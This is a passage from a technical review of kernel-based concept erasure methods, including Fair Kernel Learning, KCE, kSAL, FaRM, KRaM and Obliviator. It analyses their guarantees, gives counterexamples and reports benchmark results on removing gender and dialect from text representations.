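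A random forest, which is a nonlinear probe, recovered the category with 53% to 56% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Louizos and colleagues counted this as success. However, logistic regression, a linear probe, reached 56% to 60%. It should stay at chance once the class means agree, so even the means probably still differed. This may be because the penalty was only one of several terms in the objective and was estimated from batches of 100 reviews with 500 random Fourier features. The result is also an early example of a nominally stronger probe detecting less of the attribute than a weaker one.

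Both the decoder that receives the concept label and the MMD penalty between classes recur in the later text erasers.

### Zero correlation on fixed features

Kernel methods can also do without neural networks. Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, left the input features as they were and penalised the predictions. They looked for a function f in the RKHS of a kernel on X that minimises

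Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖² + μ · HSIC(f(X), C).

The solution is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training examples, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), with weights

α = (K + λI + (μ/n²) K_C K)⁻¹ y,

where K and K_C are the centred kernel matrices of the inputs and of the concept. Setting μ to zero gives ordinary kernel ridge regression. Each value of μ requires one matrix inversion and no gradient descent, so it is cheap to try many. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) credits this work as the first to pursue demographic parity with continuous task labels.

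The formula exists because HSIC here uses a linear kernel on the predictions, which keeps the penalty quadratic in α. The linear kernel also weakens the guarantee. With a rich enough kernel on the concept C, a penalty of zero means that the average prediction is the same for every value of C, a condition that *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) calls fairness in expectation. The spread of the predictions may still differ.

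Pérez-Suay and colleagues tested the method on a 1987 survey of 1,473 married women in Indonesia. The task was to predict whether a woman used contraception, and the concept was her education, her husband's education, her number of children or her exposure to media. They could reduce the dependence as far as they liked, but classification error increased by 2% to 5%. Removing the concept from the inputs made the results worse, because other features still conveyed it and the model could no longer use the concept itself to correct for them. They measured success by dependence and did not train a probe.

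The same work contains an early unsupervised eraser. It projects the data onto directions V that maximise the ratio

HSIC(XV, X) / HSIC(XV, C),

so it rewards dependence on the original data and penalises dependence on the concept. Akbari and colleagues later put both kinds of term into their objective for text. The ratio itself works poorly for a concept with two values. In the linear version, the denominator is zero for every direction at right angles to the difference between the class means, so the ratio is infinite for all of them and cannot rank them by how much content they keep.

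Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2020), in *Oblivious Data for Fairness with Kernels*, erased the concept from the kernel features φ(X) directly. Among all random vectors Z in the RKHS that satisfy

Cov(⟨h, Z⟩, g(C)) = 0 for every h in the RKHS and every bounded function g,

they sought the one that minimises E‖Z − φ(X)‖². The solution is

Z = φ(X) − E[φ(X) | C] + E[φ(X)].

For a concept with two values, the method subtracts the mean embedding of an example's own class from the example's embedding and adds the overall mean embedding. The features are fixed, and only the averages need to be estimated. Any kernel method can then use inner products between the new vectors in place of the original kernel matrix. Unlike LEACE, the formula needs the concept label of every new example.

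Subtracting each class's mean gives all classes the same mean in the whole feature space, but Z can still depend on the class. With a characteristic kernel, equal mean embeddings imply equal distributions only when the vectors have the form φ(x) for some actual point x. After the subtraction, Z no longer has that form.

In the two-Gaussian example, the formula can make the class easier to identify. Suppose the features are φ(x) = (x, x²), with class A following N(0, 1) and class B following N(0, 4). The class means are (0, 1) and (0, 4), and the overall mean is (0, 2.5). The formula turns an example from class A into (x, x² + 1.5) and one from class B into (x, x² − 1.5). No linear predictor can use the result to identify the class. But a probe that subtracts the square of the first coordinate from the second gets +1.5 for every example in class A and −1.5 for every example in class B, so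 it identifies the class perfectly. The best classifier on the original x was right about 66% of the time.

Grünewälder and Khaleghi acknowledge that dependence can remain and give their own example with a quadratic kernel. They also bound the dependence between w and C when Z is replaced by the nearest vector of the form φ(w). This dependence is weak if Z was already close to φ(w) and the RKHS can approximate the relevant events by functions of small norm.

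The main classification experiment simulated 1,000 students with a true grade between 1 and 4. One half of the class usually lost a point and the other half usually gained one, and the recorded pass or fail decisions reflected this bias. A support vector machine on the erased features made predictions almost independent of group. It also predicted whether the true grade was at least 2 with lower error than an ordinary support vector machine and an earlier fair classifier. Real data would contain only the biased decisions, and measuring utility against those can penalise an eraser for correcting the bias.

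### Tracing the whole trade-off

A single eraser gives one combination of utility and leakage. A group at Michigan State University, which later produced the text eraser Obliviator, set out to compute the whole curve of best combinations. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, maximise

(1 − λ) · Dep(Z, Y) − λ · Dep(Z, C),

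where every coordinate Z_j = f_j(X) is a function in the RKHS of a kernel on X. They measure dependence by

Dep(Z, C) = Σ_j Σ_β Cov(Z_j, β(C))²,

with β running over an orthonormal basis of the RKHS on the concept. Up to a small regularisation term, the coordinates must have variance 1 and be uncorrelated with one another. This also stops the encoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking Z.

The best encoder then solves a generalised eigenvalue problem,

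((1 − λ) Σ_YX* Σ_YX − λ Σ_CX* Σ_CX) f = τ (Σ_XX + γI) f,

in which each Σ is a covariance operator between the kernel features of two variables, the asterisk marks the adjoint (the counterpart of a matrix transpose), and γ sets the regularisation. Each solution f is one possible coordinate of Z, and its eigenvalue τ is what that coordinate adds to the objective. The encoder keeps the coordinates with non-negative eigenvalues, so the calculation also determines how many dimensions Z should have. As λ rises, fewer survive. Repeating it for many values of λ traces the curve. Where no task labels exist, Dep(Z, X) can replace Dep(Z, Y).

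Like Pérez-Suay and colleagues, Sadeghi and colleagues apply a kernel to the concept but let Z enter linearly, because applying a kernel to Z as well would rule out the closed-form solution. They argue that this loses little because each coordinate of Z is a weighted sum of very many kernel values, such sums tend towards a normal distribution, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance implies independence. They concede that without normality, Dep detects only whether the mean of Z changes with C.

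The argument is weak for gender or dialect because a label with two values is not normally distributed. For any concept with a few classes, Dep(Z, C) is zero exactly when all classes have the same mean vector, a condition called linear guardedness. Although the encoder is nonlinear, its output has the same guarantee that LEACE provides.

The method has a clearer advantage when the concept is continuous. In the group's simulated example, X contains cosines of hidden random angles and C contains the sines of two of them. The cosine determines the size of an angle but not its sign, so the expected sine given X is always zero, while the sine's square is almost fully determined. An adversary trained on squared error therefore learns to predict zero, which gives the encoder no training signal. A kernel on C detects the dependence because it includes functions like the square. With 18,000 examples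 and 100 values of λ, the adversarial methods did not reach independence at any setting, while the closed-form encoder covered almost the whole curve. On photographs of celebrities, where both labels were categorical, an earlier method from the group that used linear kernels on the labels did just as well.

Sadeghi and colleagues also compared their encoder with a 2019 method by Novi Quadrianto, Viktoriia Sharmanska and Oliver Thomas, which trains a neural encoder by gradient descent on HSIC itself. The 2019 method's trade-offs were worse, which Sadeghi and colleagues attribute to gradient descent not being guaranteed to find the best solution. Designers of text erasers that aim for independence face the same choice between solving a weaker problem exactly, as Sadeghi and colleagues did, and solving the right problem imperfectly.

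The closed-form encoder works on fixed features. For the photographs these were vectors of 256 numbers from a pre-trained network, much as a post-hoc text eraser starts from BERT vectors. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, trained the feature extractor too. If g is a neural network and f the closed-form encoder on top of it, their method, U-FaTE, maximises

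(1 − λ) · Dep(f(g(X)), Y) − λ · Dep(f(g(X)), C).

For each batch, the method solves for f exactly with g fixed, then updates g by gradient descent with f fixed. The second term can also compare only examples with the same task label, for fairness criteria other than demographic parity. Because the method still uses Dep as its measure, it has the same weakness for categorical concepts.

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate two curves. The first shows the best trade-off for any representation Z computed from X. The second shows the best trade-off that the relationship between the labels Y and C allows when Z can depend directly on their true values. A method below the first curve needs better optimisation, while the region between the curves can be reached only with more or better data.

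On FairFace, a set of face photographs, the task was to predict sex while hiding race, which was divided into seven groups. U-FaTE's estimated optimum for demographic parity had 94.4% accuracy and a parity violation of 3.1 percentage points. Three existing methods, including the 2019 HSIC method, had accuracies between 91.4% and 93.3% and violations between 5.8 and 6.1 points. But U-FaTE's estimates use all the available images, with none held out for testing, so they don't measure how well it would perform on new faces and are better read as a target. The target is also not a strict limit, because the alternating procedure isn't guaranteed to find the optimum, and under another fairness criterion a few models pre-trained on larger image collections did better than the estimated curve.

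## Why is linear erasure in a kernel feature space not enough?

The first kernel erasers for text also address a weaker problem that they can solve well. They map each vector X to its kernel features φ(X) and apply a linear eraser there. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced an early linear eraser for text, calls a concept guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if none of them predicts it better than by guessing the most common value. Linear erasure in feature space guards the concept against classifiers that are linear in φ(X), many of which are nonlinear in X. It was not known whether this protection extends to other classifiers.

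### A game between a projection and an adversary

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, started from a linear method that three of them had helped to develop. It pits a linear adversary with weights θ against a projection P = I − wwᵀ, which deletes one direction w of length 1:

min over θ, max over P of Σᵢ loss(cᵢ, θ·Pxᵢ).

The adversary adjusts θ to predict the concept from what P leaves, and P changes to make that as hard as possible. This game uses the vectors only through their inner products, so the kernel version (KCE) replaces xᵢ with φ(xᵢ). Ravfogel and colleagues prove that θ and w can both be written as weighted sums of the training examples' features, so the game can be computed from kernel values alone. But the computation grows with the fourth power of the number of examples, which rules out using more than a few hundred.

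They therefore use the Nyström approximation with 1,024 landmarks, which gives each text an ordinary vector of 1,024 features and makes the game linear again. They also let P be any weighted average of projections, which makes the problem convex in the adversary and concave in P. They then alternate gradient steps between the two.

The result is a set of erased features Pφ(x), but most users want a vector of the original kind. Finding one is called the pre-image problem. Ravfogel and colleagues train a neural network f that maps x to a new vector of the same size and minimises

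‖Pφ(x) − φ(f(x))‖² + ‖(I − P)φ(f(x))‖².

The first term makes the features of the new vector match the erased features. The second penalises any component that remains in the deleted direction.

If f could bring this loss to zero for every text under a Gaussian kernel, the new vectors would be fully independent of the concept. The erased features have the same mean in every class, so the new vectors would have the same mean embedding in every class. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that equal mean embeddings imply equal distributions. But exact pre-images hardly ever exist. Under a Gaussian kernel, φ(z) has length 1 for every z, while Pφ(x) is shorter than 1 whenever the projection removes anything, so only texts that the projection leaves unchanged have an exact pre-image. In the experiments, the relative error averaged 1.8% across kernels and reached 7.9%.

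### Testing with other adversaries

The main tests used GloVe vectors of the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, without the neutral class. Before erasure, every kernel classifier predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. Erasure worked inside the approximate feature space, where a linear classifier on the erased features scored 50.59%, against 50.58% for always guessing the more common class.

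Ravfogel and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the pre-images. For classifiers with the same kernel and settings as the eraser, the table gives the accuracy averaged over settings. For those with a different kernel or different settings, it gives the range of accuracies over seven erasers. The Laplace kernel resembles the Gaussian but sums absolute differences between coordinates, and the sigmoid kernel applies a tanh function to the inner product.

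| Probe | Eraser with same kernel and settings | Other erasers |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 93–96% |
| Laplace | 75% | 89–94% |
| Linear | 54% | 54–65% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 49% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | – | 97% |

Even the first column does not show every failure. With a wide Gaussian kernel (σ ≈ 2.2), the matching probe scored 49%, but with a narrower one (σ ≈ 1.6), it scored 89%. Since linear classifiers had failed to predict the concept from the erased features, this leak must come from the later steps. Either the pre-images are too inexact, or the exact kernel that the probes used captures differences that the Nyström features miss.

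The results in the second column are worse. A polynomial eraser gave no useful protection against a polynomial kernel with other settings. The neural network scored 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used, including the linear one, so the nonlinear kernels gave no extra protection against this probe. Combining several kernels did not help either. Ravfogel and colleagues had hypothesised that some single kernel would capture gender exhaustively, but concluded that their results do not support this. Their explanation is that every kernel, and every setting of a kernel, defines its own features, so deleting the direction that reveals gender in one feature space need not delete it in another.

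The erasure did little damage. The correlation between word similarities and human ratings was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 after. On BERT vectors of biographies, erasure with a Gaussian kernel lowered a linear classifier's profession accuracy from 76.9% to 74.2%. Given the neural network's 97%, utility probably stayed high because the vectors changed little. The score on a test of how strongly male and female first names associate with science and art words improved from 1.56 to about 0.74, but the improvement was about the same for linear and nonlinear kernels.

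### Removing covariance directly

Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, replaced the game with a single matrix decomposition. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) computes the cross-covariance matrix between the vectors and the concept labels and takes its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are directions in the space of X, ordered by how strongly they covary with the concept. SAL removes the first k directions by projecting the vectors onto the rest. Unlike LEACE, it does not rescale the data first. It takes less than half a second on each of the paper's datasets.

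After SAL removed one direction from GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier still predicted gender perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 50.2% after SAL removed a second. This is odd because centred data have only one direction of nonzero covariance with a two-valued concept. Probably the data were not centred, and the first direction mostly captured the average of all word vectors. Nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender after SAL removed 30 directions.

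The kernel version, kSAL, applies the same decomposition to φ(X). The feature vectors can be infinite-dimensional, but their singular vectors can be computed from the eigenvectors of KL, the product of the n × n kernel matrices for texts and labels. After deleting k directions, kSAL gives each of the n texts a vector of n − k coordinates. It therefore needs no pre-images, but its output is a set of new features, not vectors in the original representation space.

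After kSAL removed two directions, gender accuracy on GloVe fell from 99.9% to 44.5% with a quadratic kernel and from 95.7% to 50.2% with a Gaussian kernel. Shao and colleagues count both as effective removal. The classifiers used the same kernel as the eraser, which is also the case in which KCE did best. The quadratic result may still reflect some remaining gender information, because a probe guessing at random would almost never score as low as 44.5% on a balanced test set of 4,500 words, and reversing this probe's guesses would give 55.5%.

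The effects on fairness were mixed. Shao and colleagues could train on only 15,000 biographies because of limited computing resources. With a quadratic kernel, the TPR gap fell from 0.33 to 0.25 and profession accuracy stayed at 77%. With a Gaussian kernel, the gap rose from 0.23 to 0.31, while accuracy rose from 61% to 68%. They suspect accuracy rose because deleting directions reduced overfitting, which was severe with this kernel. They also acknowledge that kSAL can remove only the kinds of nonlinear correlation its features express, so a complex enough correlation could always remain.

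### What linear erasure leaves in the features

Inexact pre-images explain some of KCE's failures, but kSAL has no pre-images and shares a more basic problem with KCE. Both methods make every linear function of the erased features uncorrelated with the concept. Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops only adversaries that are linear in the kernel feature space, and that a nonlinear function of the same features may still reveal the concept.

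The two-Gaussian example shows this with a quadratic kernel and the features x and x². The class means differ only in x², so a linear eraser deletes x² and keeps x. No linear predictor can then do better than a constant, but the output is the original input x. A probe that squares it is still right about 66% of the time.

A richer kernel does not solve the problem. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the eraser deletes the direction w of the difference between the two mean embeddings. Both classes are symmetric around zero, so w is an even function. The features

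f₁(x) = k(x, 1) − k(x, −1) and f₂(x) = k(x, 2) − k(x, −2)

are odd functions. Their inner products with w are w(1) − w(−1) and w(2) − w(−2), which are both zero, so they survive the projection unchanged. Their ratio is

f₂(x)/f₁(x) = 2e^(−3/2) · cosh(x),

which grows steadily with |x|. A probe that guesses class B whenever the ratio exceeds about 0.93 applies the same rule as the best classifier on the original data. The kernel is characteristic and the feature means agree exactly, but the erasure has achieved nothing against this probe.

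A characteristic kernel gives no guarantee here because, as in Grünewälder and Khaleghi's method, the altered features generally no longer equal φ(z) for any vector z. Getting the guarantee would require applying a second kernel to the erased features and making their means agree in that kernel's feature space too, which rules out a closed-form solution.

Zero correlation between the erased features and the class would suffice if the features followed a normal distribution within each class, with the same covariance matrix in all classes. The classes could then differ only in their means, and zero correlation makes the means equal, so the distributions would be identical. It isn't enough for the features to be normal when pooled across classes. For example, if x follows N(0, 1) and a text belongs to class B exactly when |x| exceeds 0.67, then x has zero covariance with the class but determines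 it completely.

Kernel features are unlikely to meet the condition. In the one-dimensional example they are all functions of a single number, so they lie on a curve and cannot fill the space as a normal distribution does. Sadeghi and colleagues rely on projections tending towards normality. This holds for typical projections, but training a probe is a search for atypical ones.

### Erasure by rate-distortion

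Two other nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, are the usual comparison for methods that aim at independence. Both are built on a quantity from data compression called the coding rate. For erased vectors with d coordinates, it is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²)S),

where S is the average of zzᵀ over all vectors. This approximates the number of bits per vector needed to store the data with an error of about ε, and it is large when the vectors spread widely in many directions. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, used it to train classifiers. They compared R(Z) with the average rate within classes,

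Rᶜ(Z) = Σ_c p_c · ½ log₂ det(I + (d/ε²)S_c),

where p_c is the share of class c and S_c is the average of zzᵀ within it. Maximising R − Rᶜ makes each class compact and pushes the classes into different directions.

FaRM (fairness-aware rate maximisation), introduced in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022), reverses this by training a neural network to spread out the vectors of texts that share a value of the concept. The unsupervised version works on finished vectors and maximises Rᶜ(Z) + R(Z). The supervised version fine-tunes BERT to maximise a reward for predicting the task plus a small multiple of Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z). Without the reward, all the vectors could collapse together.

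Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, generalised the method to concepts that are not categories, such as a score between 0 and 1. KRaM puts the n erased vectors into the rows of a matrix M and multiplies each inner product by the similarity of the two labels:

R(Z | L) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/nε²)(MMᵀ ⊙ L)).

L is the label kernel matrix and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Raising this quantity drives apart texts with similar labels. On its own, however, it can also inflate the whole space and leave the groups separable by a curved boundary. KRaM therefore maximises

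R(Z | L) − λ|R(Z) − R(X)|,

which keeps the overall rate near its original value. The kernel in its name compares labels only. The vectors enter through ordinary inner products, so KRaM does not compare their distributions in an RKHS.

Neither objective tests for independence, because for a categorical concept both depend on the vectors only through the matrices S_c. The log-determinant is concave, so Rᶜ − R is never positive, and it is zero exactly when S_c is the same for every class. The squared MMD under the kernel (z·z′)², which is not characteristic, is zero under the same condition. Equal matrices would imply independence if every class followed a normal distribution with mean zero, but not in general.

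The condition does not even guarantee linear guardedness. Suppose all vectors lie on one axis, with every woman's biography at +1 and every man's at −1. A linear probe then identifies gender perfectly. If each group were instead an even mixture of +1 and −1, no probe could identify gender. FaRM and KRaM assign the same value to both arrangements because the average of z² is 1 for both groups in both cases.

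The terms meant to preserve content have a similar gap. The coding rate R(Z) measures how widely the vectors spread, not whether they still resemble X, so random vectors could have the same rate as the original representation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) accordingly describes KRaM's second term as preserving the original representation's coding rate.

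FaRM and KRaM remove much more of the concept than KCE or kSAL. On GloVe, a neural probe's accuracy on gender fell from 100% to 53.9% with FaRM and 52.6% with KRaM. On BERT vectors of biographies, unsupervised FaRM reduced gender accuracy from 99.6% to 55.6%, close to chance, but it also reduced profession accuracy from 80.9% to 55.8%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute the drop in profession accuracy to the correlation between gender and profession. Another cause may be that the unsupervised objective has no term comparing Z with X.

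Erasure was less reliable on tweets. When half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones were in African-American English, FaRM reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting dialect from 87.7% to 54.2%. When the shares were 60% of happy tweets and 40% of sad ones, the probe still reached 69.9% after erasure. Chance was 50% in both cases.

To measure KRaM's effect on content, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared the nearest half of the vocabulary to each word before and after erasure. On GloVe, the overlap was 65%, compared with 50% expected for random vectors, and the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.48.

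They also tested KCE on GloVe, and their neural probe recovered gender with only 63.5% accuracy, compared with the 97% that Ravfogel and colleagues had found. The two tests probably used different outputs, because the vectors in the later test spanned only 100 dimensions and had a neighbour overlap of 62%, whereas the pre-images had left word similarities almost intact. The lower accuracy is therefore not evidence that KCE's pre-images resist a neural network.

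## How does Obliviator minimise HSIC in steps?

KCE and kSAL choose a feature space first and then remove the concept linearly within it, so a probe can get round them by applying another nonlinear function to the erased features. Obliviator, the eraser that Akbari and colleagues propose, reverses the order. The eraser outputs a vector first, and the adversary may then apply any RKHS function to it. If ε_θ is a neural network with weights θ and Z = ε_θ(X) is its output, the goal is

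min over θ, max over f and g of Cov(f(Z), g(C)),

where f and g have norm 1 in the RKHSs of two characteristic kernels. When the maximum is zero, no pair of such functions correlates the vector with the concept, so Z and C are independent.

For a fixed network, this maximum is zero exactly when HSIC(Z, C) is zero, so the network can be trained on HSIC directly, without a second, adversarial network. The minimum over θ has no closed form. The same research group's earlier encoder had a closed-form solution but guaranteed only linear guardedness for gender or dialect. With Obliviator, the group gave up the closed form to aim for full independence.

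A constant output would also minimise HSIC(Z, C), so Akbari and colleagues reward useful content by minimising HSIC(Z, C) − HSIC(Z, Y) instead. They expect a single round of training on these two competing terms to end in a poor solution, so they split the training into steps. At step i, a new network maps its input X⁽ⁱ⁾ to an output Z⁽ⁱ⁾, and solving an eigenvalue problem then turns Z⁽ⁱ⁾ into the next input, X⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾.

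### The encoder loss

The network at step i minimises

HSIC(Z⁽ⁱ⁾, C) − τ_x · HSIC(Z⁽ⁱ⁾, X) − τ_i · HSIC(Z⁽ⁱ⁾, X⁽ⁱ⁾) − τ_y · HSIC(Z⁽ⁱ⁾, Y).

The first term penalises dependence on the concept. The others reward dependence on the original vectors, on the input to the current step and on the task labels. Without task labels, the last term drops out. All the terms share the kernel matrix K_Z of the output, so on n texts the loss is

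(1/n²) · trace(K_Z H(K_C − τ_x K_X − τ_i K_X⁽ⁱ⁾ − τ_y K_Y)H).

Training therefore pulls two biographies together if they share a profession or had similar vectors before, and pushes them apart if they share a gender.

For supervised erasure on biographies, Akbari and colleagues set τ_y to 4, τ_i to 0.05 and τ_x to 0.02. For unsupervised erasure, they double τ_i to 0.1 and raise τ_x to 0.05. The weights on the vectors have to stay small because X encodes gender, so rewarding dependence on X partly rewards keeping gender. In a test on BERT vectors, very large values slightly worsened the trade-off and required more steps for the same degree of erasure.

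Obliviator keeps the terms for X and X⁽ⁱ⁾ even when the task labels are known. Akbari and colleagues argue that HSIC adds up many separate patterns of dependence, and training acts only on the total. Training can remove a pattern that is weak relative to Y if that helps to lower the concept term, because the total falls only slightly. The same pattern may be stronger relative to X or X⁽ⁱ⁾, so rewarding dependence on all three makes it less likely to be lost.

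In Bias in Bios, professors outnumber rappers by 84 to 1. HSIC weights classes by their squared shares, so at equal distance from the average embedding, professors contribute about 7,000 times as much to HSIC(Z, Y). An encoder could merge rappers with another profession while barely lowering this term. The terms for the vectors may not keep such a small group distinct either, because they also give rare patterns little weight. They should do more to preserve distinctions that are common in the vectors but only loosely tied to the labels.

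### The eigenvalue problem

After training the network, Akbari and colleagues represent each output Z⁽ⁱ⁾ by 1,500 random Fourier features r(Z⁽ⁱ⁾). A weight vector w then defines a function on the output, f = w·r(Z⁽ⁱ⁾). M_C, M_X, M_i and M_Y are the sample cross-covariance matrices between these features and the kernel features of C, X, X⁽ⁱ⁾ and Y, respectively.

The largest squared covariance between f and any norm-1 function of the task label is ‖M_Y w‖², since the best such function points in the direction of M_Y w. The same holds for the other variables. The second half of the step therefore looks for weights of length 1 that maximise

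‖M_i w‖² + τ_x‖M_X w‖² + τ_y‖M_Y w‖², subject to M_C w = 0.

The constraint makes f uncorrelated with every function of the concept. To enforce it, let the columns of Q be an orthonormal basis of the null space of M_C, which contains all the vectors that M_C maps to zero, and write w = Qv. The problem becomes

Qᵀ(M_iᵀM_i + τ_x M_XᵀM_X + τ_y M_YᵀM_Y)Q v = λv.

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue λ gives the best function, the next one gives the best function orthogonal to it, and so on. Akbari and colleagues divide the eigenvalues by the largest and keep every function whose resulting value is above a threshold, which is 10⁻⁴ for BERT vectors of biographies. The values of these functions are the coordinates of X⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾. The weights in this step differ from those in the encoder loss. For supervised erasure, τ_y is 3, τ_x is 0.2, and the weight on the previous input is 1.

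For a concept with two values, M_C has rank one, so the constraint removes one dimension out of 1,500. This is essentially what kSAL does, so a nonlinear function of the new coordinates may still reveal gender. The next network has to remove this remaining information. The eigenvalue problem makes that easier by making task content more prominent without strengthening the concept again.

The threshold also compresses the vectors severely. At one intermediate point on fine-tuned BERT vectors, where probes scored about 60% on gender and 85% on profession, only three functions passed it, so three numbers replaced the original 768. These could still separate most professions, but they can hardly have held much else about a biography, such as where the person studied. Profession accuracy doesn't measure that loss, which matters to anyone who wants to erase gender before choosing a task.

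### The algorithm in order

The full procedure is as follows.

1. Set X⁽¹⁾ = X.
2. Train a new network with one hidden layer of 256 units on the encoder loss. On biographies, this takes 30 updates on the full dataset in the first step and 25 in each later step.
3. Pass every text's vector through the network to obtain Z⁽ⁱ⁾.
4. Solve the eigenvalue problem and keep the functions above the threshold.
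5. Use their values as X⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ and return to the second item, until probes for the concept score close to chance.

Obliviator needs no concept or task label for a new text. It passes the text's vector through the whole chain of trained networks and selected functions. Probing after every step gives a curve of utility against leakage, and a user can stop at any point on it.

With too few updates per step, the network doesn't learn to carry over the useful content. In that case, Akbari and colleagues suggest training it for a while without the concept term, but warn that too much of this training produces complicated vectors in which smooth RKHS functions no longer detect the concept.

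Each step computes its output only from the previous step's output, so information lost early can't be recovered, and the reward for dependence on X can only help preserve what remains. Erasure is slow near the end. On frozen BERT vectors without task labels, reducing gender-prediction accuracy from 60% to chance took about two-thirds of the total training time.

### One step compared with many

To test whether the steps are necessary, Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same loss, without the eigenvalue problem. They tried one and four hidden layers of 256 units each on BERT vectors of biographies, and measured gender and profession accuracy every 30 updates. Both accuracies fell at first, then levelled off and began to oscillate. Neither network fully erased gender, and Obliviator achieved a better trade-off between the two accuracies than either network.

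The comparison removes both the repeated training and the eigenvalue problem, so it doesn't show which one helps. It also doesn't show that every single-stage method must fail. Simai and colleagues later reduced gender accuracy to about 56% on BERT vectors in one continuous training run, with HSIC as the penalty. Their decoder receives the concept label, so it doesn't need gender information from Z. In Obliviator's loss, by contrast, the reward for dependence on X conflicts directly with the penalty, which may be why single-stage training is unstable.

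### How completely it erases

The main experiments use BERT on all three text benchmarks, in the four combinations of a frozen or fine-tuned encoder with supervised or unsupervised erasure. A frozen encoder keeps its original weights, while a fine-tuned one has first been trained on the task, which makes task content more prominent in its vectors. The baselines include INLP, AdS, kSAL, FaRM and KRaM. INLP repeatedly projects out the directions that linear classifiers use, and AdS fine-tunes BERT against an adversary.

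Obliviator reduced the accuracy of predicting the concept to near chance on every benchmark, which none of the baselines did. The table gives how many percentage points above chance the best baseline stayed.

| Setting | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment | Bias in Bios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, supervised | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Frozen, unsupervised | 12 | 9 | 8 |

A remaining gap of 8 points on biographies corresponds to about 62% accuracy on gender. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi had reported only 55.6% for FaRM on BERT vectors. The difference is probably due to the probes, since Akbari and colleagues take the highest accuracy from ten runs of two kinds of nonlinear classifier. Obliviator kept more task accuracy than the baselines at every level of concept accuracy.

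Task labels reduce the accuracy lost to erasure most clearly on tweets. With a fine-tuned encoder and supervised erasure, Obliviator removed dialect with minimal loss of accuracy on mentions and sentiment. With a frozen encoder and no task labels, the loss was more noticeable. For mentions, Akbari and colleagues also tried a fine-tuned encoder with unsupervised erasure and a frozen encoder with supervised erasure, and both preserved the task well. When labels are used during erasure, the objective rewards task content directly. Fine-tuning makes task content a larger part of X, so the reward for dependence on X protects it too.

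The task labels made less difference on frozen BERT vectors of biographies than they did for mentions. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the terms for X already cover the 28 professions fairly well, because the professions account for more of the variation in the vectors than a yes-or-no label does. With a fine-tuned encoder, unsupervised erasure preserved the professions only up to a point, and supervised erasure did much better in the late steps. By then the vectors have changed so much that dependence on X may indicate little about the profession.

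These results come from samples in which the concept and the task are not strongly correlated. When Akbari and colleagues increased the correlation between dialect and sentiment, the trade-off worsened.

### Fairness after erasure

If the erased vectors were independent of the concept, any classifier applied to them would satisfy demographic parity, so the fairness results are a further check on the erasure. The table shows both fairness metrics for frozen encoders before and after Obliviator.

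| Vectors | Demographic parity difference | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, biographies | 0.0204 → 0.0147 | 0.157 → 0.046 |
| DeepSeek, biographies | 0.0205 → 0.0120 | 0.152 → 0.066 |
| DIAL-Mention | 0.219 → 0.006 | 0.211 → 0.042 |

The parity difference almost vanishes on mentions, as it should, but for BERT it falls by only 28% on biographies. The parity difference on biographies is an average over 28 professions, and the individual differences still add up to 0.41. In a group with equal numbers of men and women, someone who saw only the predicted profession could then guess gender with about 60% accuracy. Sampling noise is unlikely to produce differences this large on a dataset of this size, so the vectors behind the BERT figures were probably not independent of gender, perhaps because they came from a step before the end of the curve.

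The TPR gap improved much more, by about 70% for BERT. Lower accuracy may explain some of that improvement. If a classifier stops recognising a rare profession altogether, its TPR for that profession is zero for both women and men, so there is no gap.

Akbari and colleagues tracked both metrics during erasure on DIAL-Sentiment. The metrics improved for both BERT and DeepSeek, and supervised erasure preserved more accuracy than unsupervised erasure. At any given level of unfairness, sentiment accuracy was higher with DeepSeek than with BERT.

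### Do stronger encoders make erasure cheaper?

Akbari and colleagues repeated the experiment on biographies with frozen vectors from three other language models. GPT-2 is about as large as BERT and also produces 768 numbers per text. Llama-3.2-1B has roughly one billion parameters and produces 2,048 numbers, and DeepSeek-7B has roughly seven billion and produces 4,096. BERT's vector comes from a special token at the start of the text, while the other three models' vectors are averages over all tokens.

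Obliviator's trade-off on GPT-2 was nearly the same as on BERT, but FaRM and KRaM did much worse on GPT-2 and left profession accuracy close to chance. Llama gave clearly better trade-offs with and without task labels. DeepSeek improved the trade-off about as much as Llama in unsupervised erasure. In supervised erasure, DeepSeek's profession accuracy fell only mildly by the time gender accuracy reached chance.

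Akbari and colleagues attribute this to disentanglement, arguing that more capable models store gender and profession more separately, so an eraser can remove one with less damage to the other. They infer from the DeepSeek result that the trade-off reflects dependencies a particular model has learned, "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". The biographies and their labels are the same for every encoder, so a loss that shrinks when the encoder changes can't come entirely from the link between gender and profession in the data.

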